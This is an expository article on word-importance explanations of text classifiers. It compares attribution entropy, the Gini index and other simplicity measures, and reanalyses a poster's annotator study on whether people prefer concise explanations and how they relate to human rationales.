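# Do people prefer simpler explanations of text classifiers, and are those explanations more faithful?

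## Word-importance explanations and how their simplicity is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, classifiers can label film reviews as positive or negative, flag social-media posts as hate speech, or determine whether one sentence follows from another. Developers train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled, and it then gives any new text a probability for each category. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, with millions of internal numbers that nobody can read as reasons, so the user sees the label "negative" without an explanation.

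Feature attribution is a common way to explain a text classifier's output to a user. It gives each word a number, called its weight, for the word's influence on the output. Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "I had a bad day" negative. One explanation might put nearly all the weight on "bad", while another might put half the weight there and divide the rest among the other four words. An explanation is concise if it concentrates its weight on few words, and broad if it spreads its weight over many. Researchers want to know which kind people prefer, and whether that kind also describes the classifier more accurately. Both questions require a measure of simplicity, and the available measures sometimes give different results.

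### Where the weights come from

A classifier works on numbers, so software first converts the text into numbers. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, describe the usual encodings: a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, or an embedding, which gives each word in the sentence its own list of numbers. Attribution methods trace the output back through this encoding to the words.

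Gradient-based methods measure how quickly the model's output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly, and they give larger weights to words whose changes affect the output more. Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, adds up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual text, so that the weights sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs.

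Perturbation-based methods instead blank out words, run the classifier again and record how much the output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. SHAP averages a word's contribution over different combinations of the other words. All of these methods are commonly used on language models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and two variants of the gradient methods on five of them.

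Two methods can give different weights to the same sentence and the same classifier, so one decision may have both a concise and a broad explanation. Concision also depends on the classifier. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied Integrated Gradients to two image classifiers that both correctly recognised a bird. The explanation was much more concentrated for the classifier trained on deliberately altered images than for the one trained in the ordinary way. A concise explanation can therefore result from the method or the classifier, and readers cannot tell which from the weights alone.

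Software usually displays the weights as a heat map, with stronger shading for words with larger weights. It often uses one colour for words that count towards the label and another for words that count against it. A concise explanation appears as a sentence with one brightly shaded word, while a broad one has colour across most of the sentence.

The literature has several terms for judging the quality of a heat map. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used. Researchers mostly test it by deleting or keeping the highlighted words and checking how the output changes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. A human rationale is the set of words that a person marks as the reason for a label. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's output when given the explanation, though Sun, Atanasova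 and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, train a second model to make the predictions in place of the person.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a heat map that highlights "bad" will persuade most readers and match most human rationales, even if the classifier reacted to the word "I".

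### Why anyone wants a simple explanation

The usual argument for simple explanations is that people cannot process much information at once, so an explanation should use few features. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) give this as their reason for wanting low complexity, and Sun and colleagues repeat it for text. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, many authors simply report the size of an explanation, reasoning that it should not overwhelm the user.

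The central example in the literature on preferences comes from *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop poster by Sinha, Mickus and colleagues. It describes a hypothetical system that detects tumours in images. Ideally, the system would identify a tumour using only the pixels that show it and its telltale signs. An equally accurate system that highlighted the entire image would be less useful because it wouldn't show the doctor where to look.

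The example is persuasive partly because a tumour is small. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) discusses the opposite case, a satellite image labelled "forest" in which trees fill nearly the whole frame. A correct explanation has to highlight nearly the whole frame too, so a measure that rewards concentration gives it a lower score. Texts vary in the same way. A review that calls a film "unwatchable" is recognisably negative from that one word, while a sarcastic review may owe its negative meaning to the entire sentence.

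The value of simplicity also depends on the reader's purpose. Chalasani and colleagues consider a loan decision, where customers and regulators want the reason in simple terms. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe a scientist studying a model of protein interactions who would gladly spend time on a longer explanation, because the scientist can easily rule out a false lead but won't see one that the explanation omits. They define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but acknowledge that the formulas in use all measure some notion of size.

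Researchers have mostly cared more about correctness than ease of use. The abstract of *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, the workshop paper behind the poster, criticises the earlier literature for tending to dismiss usefulness as achievable only by giving up correctness. That literature leaves open what happens when someone favours the simpler explanation.

### Attribution entropy

The measure that Sinha and colleagues use comes from Bhatt and colleagues, and it takes two steps. Let w₁, …, wₙ be the weights of the n words. The first step discards the signs and divides by the total, so that the weights become shares that add up to one:

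pᵢ = |wᵢ| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The second step takes the entropy of those shares, a quantity from information theory that measures how evenly a total is divided:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

A word with no weight adds nothing to the sum. H is zero when one word has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n words share the weight equally. We call H the attribution entropy, and the lower it is, the simpler the explanation.

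Bhatt and colleagues call this quantity "complexity", which is accurate. The 2025 poster calls it "simplicity", although a higher value means a less simple explanation. The poster's opening illustration has two bar charts for "I had a bad day", with "simplicity" scores of 0.96 and 0.44, and by the formula the chart scoring 0.44 is the simpler one. Anyone who reads the poster's correlations without reversing the sign will draw the opposite conclusion from several findings.

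The base of the logarithm also differs. Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, while the poster uses base 2, which gives the entropy in bits. One bit is about 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The base doesn't change which of two explanations counts as simpler, but it matters when comparing figures across papers.

As a worked example, here are three made-up explanations of the same five-word sentence. Explanation A gives 0.1 to each of "I", "had" and "a", 0.5 to "bad" and 0.2 to "day". Explanation B gives 0.9 to "bad" and 0.025 to each of the other words. Explanation C gives 0.9 to "I" and 0.025 to each of the other words.

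In A, three words have a share of 0.1, and each contributes 0.1 × log₂ 10, or about 0.33 bits. "Bad" contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits and "day" contributes 0.2 × log₂ 5, or about 0.46 bits, so the total is 1.96 bits. In B, "bad" contributes only 0.14 bits, because the logarithm of a share close to one is close to zero. The other four words contribute 0.13 bits each, so the total is 0.67 bits. C has the same five shares in a different order, so its total is also 0.67 bits. An even spread over the five words would give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

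Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives the number of equally weighted words that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture. This number is about 3.9 for explanation A and about 1.6 for both B and C.

In explanation B, the four minor words hold a tenth of the weight but produce four-fifths of the entropy. If the software rounded their weights down to zero, the entropy would fall from 0.67 to zero, while the heat map would look almost the same. Subhash and colleagues remark that the measure is convenient to compute but may or may not match how people think of complexity. A mismatch seems likely, for example, when an explanation has many tiny weights. The poster's annotators judged by eye which explanation was more concise, so their answers offer some check on whether the measure matches people's judgments.

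### Counting words, and the Gini index

Counting the words with non-zero weights is an alternative to entropy, but it doesn't distinguish between A, B, C and the even spread in the example, which all have five. Hurley and Rickard (2008) explain in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, a signal processing paper, that this happens because a count treats an infinitesimally small value like a large one. Attribution methods rarely output exact zeros, so for most sentences the count is just the number of words.

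Researchers therefore count only the weights above some threshold, as Dhaini and colleagues do in one of their two complexity measures. The count depends on the threshold, and neither the sentence nor the classifier determines which threshold is right. At a threshold of 0.05, explanation A has five important words and ties with the even spread. At 0.15, it has two. At 0.3, it has one and ties with B, while the even spread has none.

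The Gini index avoids the threshold. Economists devised it to measure the inequality of wealth, and it transfers directly: the words are the citizens and the weights are their fortunes. Sort the shares from smallest to largest and write p₍₁₎, …, p₍ₙ₎ for the sorted list. The index is then

G = 1 − 2 × [the sum over k of p₍ₖ₎ × (n − k + ½) / n]

Unlike entropy, the index rises as the weight concentrates on fewer words. It is zero when all words share the weight equally and 1 − 1/n when one of n words holds all of it, so a five-word sentence cannot score above 0.8.

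| Explanation of "I had a bad day" | Entropy (bits) | Entropy ÷ log₂ 5 | Non-zero weights | Weights above 0.05 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: half the weight on "bad" | 1.96 | 0.84 | 5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| B: 0.9 on "bad" | 0.67 | 0.29 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| C: 0.9 on "I" | 0.67 | 0.29 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Even spread | 2.32 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |

Entropy and the Gini index rank these explanations in the same order, as they generally do in clear-cut cases, but they can disagree when explanations are closer in simplicity. For example, one explanation might have a dominant word, with shares of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and another two strong words, with shares of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05). The first is simpler by entropy (1.77 bits against 1.82), but the second is simpler by the Gini index (0.42 against 0.40). These differences are small, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions about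 human preferences from pairs this close.

Hurley and Rickard make the strongest case for the Gini index. They set out six conditions that a measure of sparsity should meet, most of them from the study of wealth, and tested fifteen measures against them. Sparsity should fall when weight shifts from a heavy item to a lighter one, or when the same amount is added to every item. It should rise when one item grows ever larger, or when items of zero weight are added. It should stay the same when every weight is multiplied by a constant, or when the whole list is duplicated. Only the Gini index met all six conditions. A version of Shannon entropy met none, but they computed it from squared weights, so that result does not apply to the entropy measure used by Bhatt and colleagues.

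With its sign reversed, that entropy meets four of the six conditions. It fails those on duplication and adding zeros, but it is not clear that this is a fault for text. Writing the example sentence twice, with explanation A repeated on the second copy, raises the entropy by one bit to 2.96 but leaves the Gini index at 0.36, although the reader has twice as many shaded words to look at. Adding five zero-weight words instead leaves the entropy at 1.96 but raises the Gini index from 0.36 to 0.68, although the shaded words are the same. If simplicity means less effort for the reader, entropy is the better measure in both cases. Hurley and Rickard acknowledge that the duplication condition is arguable for some applications.

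Another rival measure, effective complexity, differs in that one has to run the classifier to compute it. In the version that Subhash and colleagues describe, it is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be kept for the model's output to stay within a set tolerance. Suppose the classifier relies on "bad". For explanation B, keeping the top word is enough. For explanation C, the top word is "I", so at least one more word must be kept. Effective complexity therefore separates two explanations that have the same entropy, but it does so by including some faithfulness in the measure of simplicity, which makes it harder to study how the two are related. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) uses the same name for a different measure, the number of values above a threshold.

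No single measure of simplicity has become standard. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, for example, reports effective complexity, entropy, the share of features above a threshold and the Gini index.

### What the entropy leaves out

Explanations B and C have the same entropy, though most readers would find B obvious and C baffling. Entropy depends on how the weight is divided among the words, not on which words receive it. That is fine for a measure of simplicity, but it means that low entropy is not evidence that an explanation is sensible or faithful. If the training texts happened to pair first-person sentences with complaints, C could describe the classifier accurately and B could be plausible but wrong.

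The first step of the calculation removes the sign of each weight. In "a clever but tedious film", an explanation might give "clever" a weight of +0.5 and "tedious" a weight of −0.5. Its entropy is one bit, the same as if both weights were positive. People do read the signs, however. Mollas and colleagues imagine a loan applicant whose score of 70 falls short of the required 75. Her explanation gives a small weight to her co-applicant's income, so she replaces a friend who earns $1,000 with her mother, who earns $1,200, and expects her score to rise slightly. When it stays at 70, she stops trusting both the explanation and the system. She had expected the weight to show which way her score would move, which entropy does not measure.

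The same step also removes the absolute size of the weights. If every weight in explanation A were divided by a hundred, the entropy would still be 1.96 bits, even though the explanation would then attribute hardly any influence to any word.

Entropy also doesn't depend on where the important words appear. Hurley and Rickard treat this as a basic requirement, which is sensible for the coefficients of a signal but less so for a sentence. Readers can take in two adjacent shaded words, such as "not good", at a glance, but they have to guess at the connection between two shaded words at opposite ends of a long paragraph, even though the entropy is the same. Some newer methods score whole spans of neighbouring words, which Sun and colleagues describe as a way of making explanations more coherent.

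Text length causes more trouble in practice, because the maximum entropy grows with the number of words. Weight spread evenly over five words gives 2.32 bits, and over forty words it gives 5.32. An explanation that divides its weight equally among four words scores 2 bits in a text of any length, whether those words are the whole text or a tenth of it. Dividing the entropy by log n, where n is the number of words in the text, puts every text on a scale from 0 to 1. The same explanation then scores 1.00 in a four-word text and 0.38 in a forty-word text. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, rescales the entropy to that range. The division can change the result when short posts are compared with long reviews, but not when two explanations of the same sentence are compared, since n is the same for both.

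Averaging several explanations can produce one that is less simple than any of them. Averaging is attractive when methods disagree, because their errors partly cancel. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the effect on simplicity with two explanations of an input that has only two features. One has weights (−1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Each puts all its weight on a single feature, so its entropy is zero, the minimum. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), splits the weight evenly and has the maximum entropy that two features allow. Similarly, averaging explanations B and C of the example sentence gives an entropy of 1.43 bits, more than twice that of either.

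Averaging can instead lower entropy when two explanations give the same word opposite signs. The average of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) is (0.5, 0), so two explanations of maximum entropy combine into one of minimum entropy because the second word's values cancel out. The heat map then highlights only the first word, even though each method gave both words scores of equal size. Bhatt and colleagues address the more common case, in which averaging makes an explanation broader, with procedures that move towards the average only as far as the entropy permits.

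## What annotators chose between concise and broad explanations

Attribution entropy ranks explanations without human readers. To learn how people respond to the same differences, Sinha and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of explanations and asked three questions about each pair. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which explanation was more concise. It is less clear whether they also preferred it. The poster reports a moderate human preference for simplicity, but its figures show only a weak preference for the concise explanation and a lot of disagreement.

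### Sentences, models and questions

The texts came from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews that people labelled positive or negative. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks, includes SST-2 as a single-sentence task. An annotator can take in a whole heat map at a glance because each text is only one sentence.

The explanations came from 24 classifiers built on versions of BERT, a neural network that Google trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) released the 24 versions in *Well-Read Students Learn Better* for uses where memory and time are limited. They have 2 to 12 layers and 4.4 to 110.1 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Further training on labelled sentences turns each version into a sentiment classifier, and the small ones are noticeably worse at the task. According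 to the model card for Google's *BERT Miniatures*, the smallest version labels 83.2% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly, while two middle-sized versions get almost 90%.

An attribution method normally gives one explanation per sentence and classifier. So unless Sinha and colleagues mixed several methods, the two explanations in a pair described different classifiers. One heat map might be broader because its classifier used more of the sentence.

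The two classifiers might have disagreed about the label. Given Google's accuracy figures, the smallest version and the one with 41.7 million parameters must label at least 6% of the test sentences differently. An annotator who saw one heat map for "positive" and another for "negative" might have picked the one with the right label. Sinha and colleagues do not report whether the annotators saw the labels.

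For each pair, the annotators chose one explanation on each of three criteria. The simplicity question was "which explanation assigns weights to fewer words (concise)?" The appropriateness question was "which puts greater emphasis on words you would have paid attention?" The sensicality question was "Which is easy to make sense of (i.e reconstruct a reasoning)?"

None of these questions asks which explanation the annotator prefers. The simplicity question is about a visible property of the heat map, which annotators can judge whether or not they like concise explanations, so evidence of a preference has to come from the other two questions. If annotators tend to find the more concise explanation more appropriate, or easier to make sense of, they favour it in that respect. Even then, they may have chosen a heat map with one bright word because it was the right word, not because the explanation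 was concise.

Since the poster also uses "simplicity" for the entropy, "conciseness" is a safer name for what the annotators judged.

### What the poster leaves out

Sinha and colleagues do not report how many pairs the annotators judged, how they selected the pairs, which attribution method produced the weights or which correlation coefficient they used. A longer paper may contain these details, but it does not seem to be publicly available. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) links only to the poster, and Sinha's June 2025 CV lists the paper without a link. The abstract of *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* presents three findings about simple explanations, none of which concerns the annotators' choices.

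The number of pairs matters most, because it determines how much chance could have affected the results. The main evidence for a preference is the correlation of 0.29 between the conciseness and appropriateness choices. With 50 pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.01 to 0.53, or from almost no relationship to a strong one. With 100 pairs it would run from 0.10 to 0.46, and with 500 from 0.21 to 0.37. These intervals assume that the pairs are independent, so they would be wider if many pairs shared a sentence.

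The selection of pairs matters too. For any one sentence, 24 classifiers allow 276 different pairs, so three people could have judged only a small sample. If the researchers favoured pairs with a large difference in entropy, they made the conciseness question easy to answer and any preference for concision easier to detect. If they drew pairs at random, many would have contained two similar heat maps, and the annotators' choices between those would have been nearly random.

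How broad an explanation is depends on the attribution method and, with BERT, on how word pieces are counted. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and an attribution method can give each piece its own weight. If a word with half the total weight is split into three equally weighted pieces, counting them separately adds about 0.8 bits to the entropy, although a reader still sees one word. Researchers can avoid this by adding up the pieces' weights, but Sinha and colleagues do not report whether they did.

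It matters less that the poster doesn't name the correlation coefficient. When both variables have only two possible values, as with two annotators who each choose one of two explanations, the common Pearson and Spearman coefficients are identical. They can differ for the entropy gap, which takes many values. Spearman's is more likely, since the poster names it for the other experiments. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) also used it to study the same BERT models.

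### How far the annotators agreed

Correlations between annotators' choices are easier to understand as percentages of agreement. If each annotator picks the left-hand explanation about half the time, as one would expect if the researchers placed the explanations at random, the correlation r is the share of pairs on which two annotators agree minus the share on which they differ. They therefore agree on (1 + r)/2 of the pairs. A correlation of zero means that they agree half the time, as they would by chance.

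The chance that all three annotators agree follows from the same assumption. It is one plus the sum of the three correlations, all divided by four. The table below lists the correlations that Sinha and colleagues report and the percentages calculated from them.

| Question | Correlation between two annotators | Two annotators choose the same | All three choose the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.84 to 0.92 | 92 to 96% | 90% |
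| Appropriateness | 0.21 to 0.35 | 61 to 68% | 47% |
| Sensicality | 0.23 to 0.32 | 62 to 66% | 46% |
| Coin tosses | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The annotators could evidently see which explanation was more concise. On the other two questions, they agreed more often than chance would predict, but in more than half the pairs one of the three disagreed with the others.

The poster's agreement tables also give higher correlations, 0.69 to 0.77 for appropriateness and 0.71 to 0.73 for sensicality, between each annotator and what looks like a pooled vote. These figures are within 0.03 of what adding up the three annotators' choices would produce, and they do not fit a majority vote. Each annotator's own choice is part of that sum, so some correlation is guaranteed. Even three people choosing by coin toss would each correlate at 0.58 with their combined total. Only the lower figures in the table above measure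 agreement between annotators.

### Did they favour the concise explanation?

The annotators' conciseness votes correlate at 0.29 with their appropriateness votes and at 0.27 with their sensicality votes. If each vote is treated as a single choice between two explanations, the one they found more concise was also the more appropriate in 64.5% of pairs and the easier to make sense of in 63.5%. Both figures would be 50% if the votes were unrelated. The appropriateness and sensicality votes agree much more often, with a correlation of 0.67, or the same choice in 83.5% of pairs.

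These percentages slightly overstate the agreement, because they seem to compare pooled votes, and pooling cancels some of the disagreement. If each pooled vote is the sum of three choices, the average correlation between a single conciseness choice and a single appropriateness choice is about 0.20. A person would then choose the same explanation as more concise and more appropriate in about 60% of pairs.

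All of this assumes that the explanations appeared in random order, or at least that the researchers coded the choices as if they had. If they instead recorded whether annotators chose the explanation with the lower entropy, the choices might not be evenly split, and the correlation could mislead. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, annotators picked the lower-entropy explanation as more concise in 80, as easier to make sense of in 30, and as both in 29. The correlation between the two sets of choices would be 0.27, as reported. Yet annotators would have found the explanation they called more concise easier to make sense of in only 48 pairs, which shows no preference for concise explanations.

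The example is contrived, and random order is the more natural design, but the example shows why a percentage would have been more useful than a correlation. Sinha and colleagues do not report how often the annotators judged the more concise explanation more appropriate, the figure that would most directly answer the question.

### The entropy gap

The poster also correlates the annotators' votes with the entropy gap, which is the difference in attribution entropy between the two explanations in a pair. The correlation is −0.63 for conciseness, −0.36 for appropriateness and −0.22 for sensicality.

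The negative correlations need some interpretation because the poster defines the gap as an absolute value, the larger entropy minus the smaller. This gap is the same whichever explanation is on the left, so with random placement it should not correlate with a preference for the left or right explanation. A correlation as strong as −0.63 suggests that the researchers either used a signed difference, such as the first explanation's entropy minus the second's, or listed each pair in order of entropy.

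On either reading, the negative sign almost certainly means that annotators tended to choose the lower-entropy explanation as the concise one. Otherwise, they would have called the broader explanation concise more often as the gap widened, which no one who understood the question would do. If the same coding applies to the other two questions, annotators also tended to find the lower-entropy explanation more appropriate and easier to understand.

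If the gap is a signed difference and the order was random, a correlation of −0.36 is evidence that annotators leaned towards the low-entropy explanation. If the pairs were ordered by entropy, the correlation shows only that annotators leaned further towards the low-entropy explanation as the gap widened. They could still have found the broad explanation more appropriate in most pairs, provided they did so less often when the gap was large.

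The entropy measure of Bhatt and colleagues tracks what people see as concise fairly well, with a correlation of −0.63. A graded quantity cannot correlate perfectly with a choice between two options. With the signed gap in entropy between the two explanations, the maximum strength would be about 0.80 for Pearson's coefficient, if the gaps follow a bell curve, and about 0.87 for Spearman's. The observed correlation is therefore around three-quarters of the maximum.

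The annotators agreed closely with one another, so random error can't explain the remaining quarter. They seem to have shared an idea of conciseness that differs somewhat from entropy. Faint weights are a plausible cause, since they raise entropy but an annotator counting shaded words would probably ignore them.

Appropriateness correlates slightly more strongly with the entropy gap than with the conciseness votes (0.36 against 0.29, ignoring the sign), while sensicality correlates slightly more strongly with the conciseness votes (0.27 against 0.22). The number of pairs is unknown, so these differences of 0.07 and 0.05 could easily be chance. If the appropriateness difference is real, it may arise because both entropy and the appropriateness question depend on how strongly an explanation emphasises its main words.

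### Correcting for disagreement

Disagreement between annotators may make their preference for concise explanations look weaker than it is. If two people often differ about which explanation is more appropriate, some of their choices reflect hasty reading or an arbitrary choice, and this randomness weakens the measured correlation between concision and preference. A two-step statistical correction can account for this.

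The first is the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a pooled vote, meaning the share of its variation that reflects a view the annotators have in common. For k annotators whose choices correlate at r̄ on average, it is

reliability = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The average correlations are 0.87 for conciseness, 0.30 for appropriateness and 0.28 for sensicality. With three annotators, the reliabilities are 0.95, 0.56 and 0.53.

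The second step, called disattenuation, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For conciseness and appropriateness, this gives 0.29 / √(0.95 × 0.56), or about 0.40. The entropy gap has no annotator error because it is calculated from a formula, so correcting its correlations requires only the reliability of the votes.

| Comparison | Reported correlation | Corrected for disagreement |
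|---|---|---|
| Conciseness and appropriateness | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Conciseness and sensicality | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Appropriateness and sensicality | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Entropy gap and conciseness | −0.63 | −0.65 |
| Entropy gap and appropriateness | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Entropy gap and sensicality | −0.22 | −0.30 |

The corrected figures estimate what a very large panel would show, with individual errors averaged out. By this estimate, the preference for concision is moderate, as the poster describes it, but far from decisive. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so conciseness would account for about a sixth of the variation in what a large panel found appropriate.

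However, the corrected correlation of 1.23 between appropriateness and sensicality is impossible, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. Chance could be partly responsible, given the unknown number of pairs, but more likely an assumption of the method has failed. Disattenuation is valid only if an annotator's errors on one question are unrelated to their errors on the other. If someone misreads a sentence and answers both questions based on that misreading, the errors match, and the correction counts the match as agreement about the explanations.

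If we again assume that the pooled votes are sums, we can estimate the size of this effect. Three annotators on each question give nine combinations of one appropriateness choice and one sensicality choice, and the two choices correlate at about 0.35 on average. That is higher than the correlation between two annotators answering the same question, which averages 0.30 for appropriateness and 0.28 for sensicality. Choices by different people on different questions should correlate at no more than about 0.29, so each annotator's own two answers must correlate at 0.48 or more to bring the average up to 0.35. This means that an annotator makes the same choice on both questions in at least 74% of pairs.

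Each annotator's answers to the two questions therefore agreed more than different annotators' answers to the same question. Annotators may have made one overall judgment of each pair and used it to answer both questions. Or the two questions may mean nearly the same thing to readers, since the words they would have paid attention to are also the words they would use to reconstruct the reasoning. Either way, the results for appropriateness and sensicality are not independent evidence for a preference.

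Annotators with no view on which explanation was more appropriate might well have repeated the answer they had just given about conciseness. The correction would not reveal this, because they made too few errors on conciseness to show whether their other answers matched those errors. If annotators repeated their answer in about one pair in five, and concision played no part in their other choices, this would produce the whole correlation of 0.29. Asking the questions in random order, or on separate days, would help to rule this out. Sinha and colleagues do not report the order in which they asked them.

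A more basic objection to the correction comes from Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, two of whom co-wrote the poster. They argue that disagreement between annotators is often a legitimate feature of language, and that researchers should not treat it as mere noise. If that holds here, the three annotators may have had different and equally reasonable views about which words matter in a review. The corrected figure of 0.40 would then describe the average taste of a large panel, which no individual need share. One annotator might strongly favour concise explanations while another slightly favoured broad ones. The poster does not give correlations between the criteria for each annotator separately, so readers cannot check this.

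### Beyond these annotators and sentences

Research on explaining neural networks often uses three annotators. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested written descriptions of a language model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that certain texts activate. Three annotators each judged 50 features, using the description to pick which of two texts activated the feature. With the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50. *C²R* (2026) also had three annotators, who each made 450 predictions about when such features would be active.

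Using three annotators is easier to defend in those studies, because each answer was right or wrong. A few careful annotators are enough to show that a description contains the information needed for the task. Ratings of appropriateness and sensicality have no correct answer and are meant to show what people in general think, so it matters much more who the annotators are. *C²R* gives the number of judgements and describes the annotators as recruited from the university, with high-school-level English. Sinha and colleagues do not report who their annotators were or whether they knew the purpose of the study. More pairs would not solve this problem, because they would only measure the same three people's opinions more precisely.

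Text length probably matters too. A single sentence takes little attention to read, and the entropy gap can vary less in it than in a long text. People might care more about concision when faced with a full page of shaded words. But the meaning of a longer text is less likely to depend on one or two words, which could lead people to prefer broader explanations. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger without a similar study on longer texts.

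Film reviews also suit concise explanations, because one word often determines the label, whereas deciding whether one sentence follows from another usually requires comparing several words in each. The poster's other experiments cover that task and hate speech, but annotators didn't choose between a concise and a broad explanation in any of them.

Finally, the classifiers date from 2019, and the largest has 110.1 million parameters. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez included five language models of around a billion parameters in their own study, but the annotator study included none of that size, and even those are small by current standards. The age of the models may affect which heat maps people see, because a different model can spread its weight differently over the same sentence, and a preference measured on one set of explanations may not carry over to another. The models' age does not affect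 whether people can recognise a concise heat map.

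## Appropriateness: does the explanation mark the words a reader would mark?

Annotators judged appropriateness by saying which explanation put more emphasis on the words they would have paid attention to. This meant comparing the heat maps with their own reading of the sentence. The comparison doesn't involve the classifier, so appropriateness is a form of plausibility.

This often makes little difference, because a good sentiment classifier reacts to many of the same words as people do. It matters when a classifier has learned a real pattern that readers don't expect.

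### When "problems" is good news

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews from five product categories. These classifiers give each word a fixed coefficient and add up the contributions of the words in a review. They worked well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of at least 0.90. Yet the word "problems" counted towards a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative review, because customers mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

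Explaining a logistic regression requires no approximation because its coefficients are the classifier, so an explanation that gives "problems" a large positive weight is faithful. To learn what readers think of such words, Qu and colleagues showed four words to each of 300 people. They chose only words whose removal made a classifier significantly worse.

Fifty of the participants, relying only on intuition, guessed the direction of the word correctly half the time. They both got the direction right and agreed that the system should treat the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases. Random guessing would produce the same two figures. Qu and colleagues picked the words because they were unintuitive, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary explanations contain such words.

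Another fifty participants saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. They got the direction right significantly more often than the group without help, but did not rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Showing people evidence that a weight is correct was apparently not enough to make it seem reasonable to them.

The participants judged single words, and they might have rated a heat map more favourably. A reader of "works without any problems" may well pay attention to "problems", so a heat map that shows only the size of each weight would look appropriate. If its colours also marked "problems" as a positive word, it would look wrong. "Minutes" predicts a positive review because customers write that a product takes "5 minutes to install", but few readers would pick that word out, so marking it would look less appropriate.

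A reader might also mark "no problems" as a phrase. But these classifiers treat each word separately, and Qu and colleagues deleted common function words before training. Standard lists of such words include "no", so the classifiers probably never received it.

When a heat map looks inappropriate, the explanation may be inaccurate. It may also accurately describe a classifier that learned an accidental pattern in its training data, or one that found a real pattern the reader hasn't thought of. Annotators can't tell these cases apart by looking at the weights, and only the first is a fault in the explanation.

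### Entropy and human rationales

To study appropriateness, researchers can compare any number of explanations with the same human rationales instead of asking people about every heat map. Sinha and colleagues did this with *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a hate-speech dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 words per post, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4 words.

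Sinha and colleagues correlated the explanations' attribution entropy with their divergence from the pooled human rationales, separately for each of 24 BERT classifiers. Divergence measures how differently an explanation and the rationales distribute weight across words, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. A positive correlation means broad explanations tend to be further from the human rationales than concise ones.

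They pooled the annotators' marks in three ways, which they call relaxed, average and strict but do not define. Going by the names, relaxed pooling counts a word if any annotator marked it, average pooling gives it the share of annotators who marked it, and strict pooling counts it only if all of them did. The choice can matter, as in an example from *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) in which three annotators read a post attacking people who support immigration. Two called it hate speech and marked words for the groups and topics involved. The third called it offensive and also marked "idiot". The annotators marked nine words between them, but all three agreed on only four. Strict pooling would drop "idiot", although that word may have decided the third annotator's label.

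Sinha and colleagues also report two kinds of random baseline without defining them. Presumably, "shuffled" means they moved the pooled marks to random words in the same post, and "uniform" means they spread the target over all the words. The table gives the mean correlations and, in brackets, the lowest and highest values, presumably across the 24 classifiers.

| Pooling | Human rationales | Shuffled baseline |
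|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.27 (0.13 to 0.52) | 0.23 (−0.15 to 0.39) |
| Average | 0.41 (0.24 to 0.59) | 0.22 (−0.16 to 0.38) |
| Strict | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.76) | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.38) |

The uniform baseline has a mean of 0.30 and ranges from 0.13 to 0.55, so relaxed pooling does no better than chance. Average pooling has a higher mean than either baseline, but its range overlaps a good deal with theirs. Only strict pooling is clearly better than the baselines, since its lowest value is about the same as their highest.

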